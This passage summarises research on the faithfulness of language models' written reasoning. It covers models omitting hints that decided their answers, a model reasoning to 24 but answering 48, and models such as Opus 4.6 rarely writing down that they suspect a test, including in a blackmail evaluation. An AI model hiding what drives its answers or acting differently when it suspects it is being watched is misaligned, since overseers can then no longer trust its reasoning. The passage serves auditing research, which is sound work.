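A model's written reasoning is much less informative when the model can answer without it. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work found that models left hints out of their written reasoning even when the hints had determined their answers. Asking the model directly didn't help much either. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had built the test so that about half the answers changed.

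Even when a model's written reasoning is correct, it may not explain the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a problem on which Opus 4.6 repeatedly and correctly calculated 24 in its reasoning but kept answering 48. They had suspected that the model had memorized mathematics problems with wrong answers.

A model can leave much of its apparent awareness of being tested out of what it writes. In 16 evaluations, the autoencoder's descriptions often suggested that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, but the model wrote that it might be in a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts in only one of them, the blackmail scenario. The older Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected this in most runs of its blackmail test. The rates therefore depend heavily on the model and scenario and can't be carried over to newer models.

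There is some evidence that when a model voices suspicion of being tested, the statement depends on its internal state. On three alignment evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted a direction for being tested from Opus 4.6's activations, and the model voiced suspicion less often the more they subtracted, though steering might have suppressed the words without changing any underlying belief. Written suspicion is therefore worth taking seriously, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model suspects nothing. In the blackmail scenario, the text revealed suspicion that the autoencoder missed, so an auditor with access to the activations still has reason to read what the model wrote.
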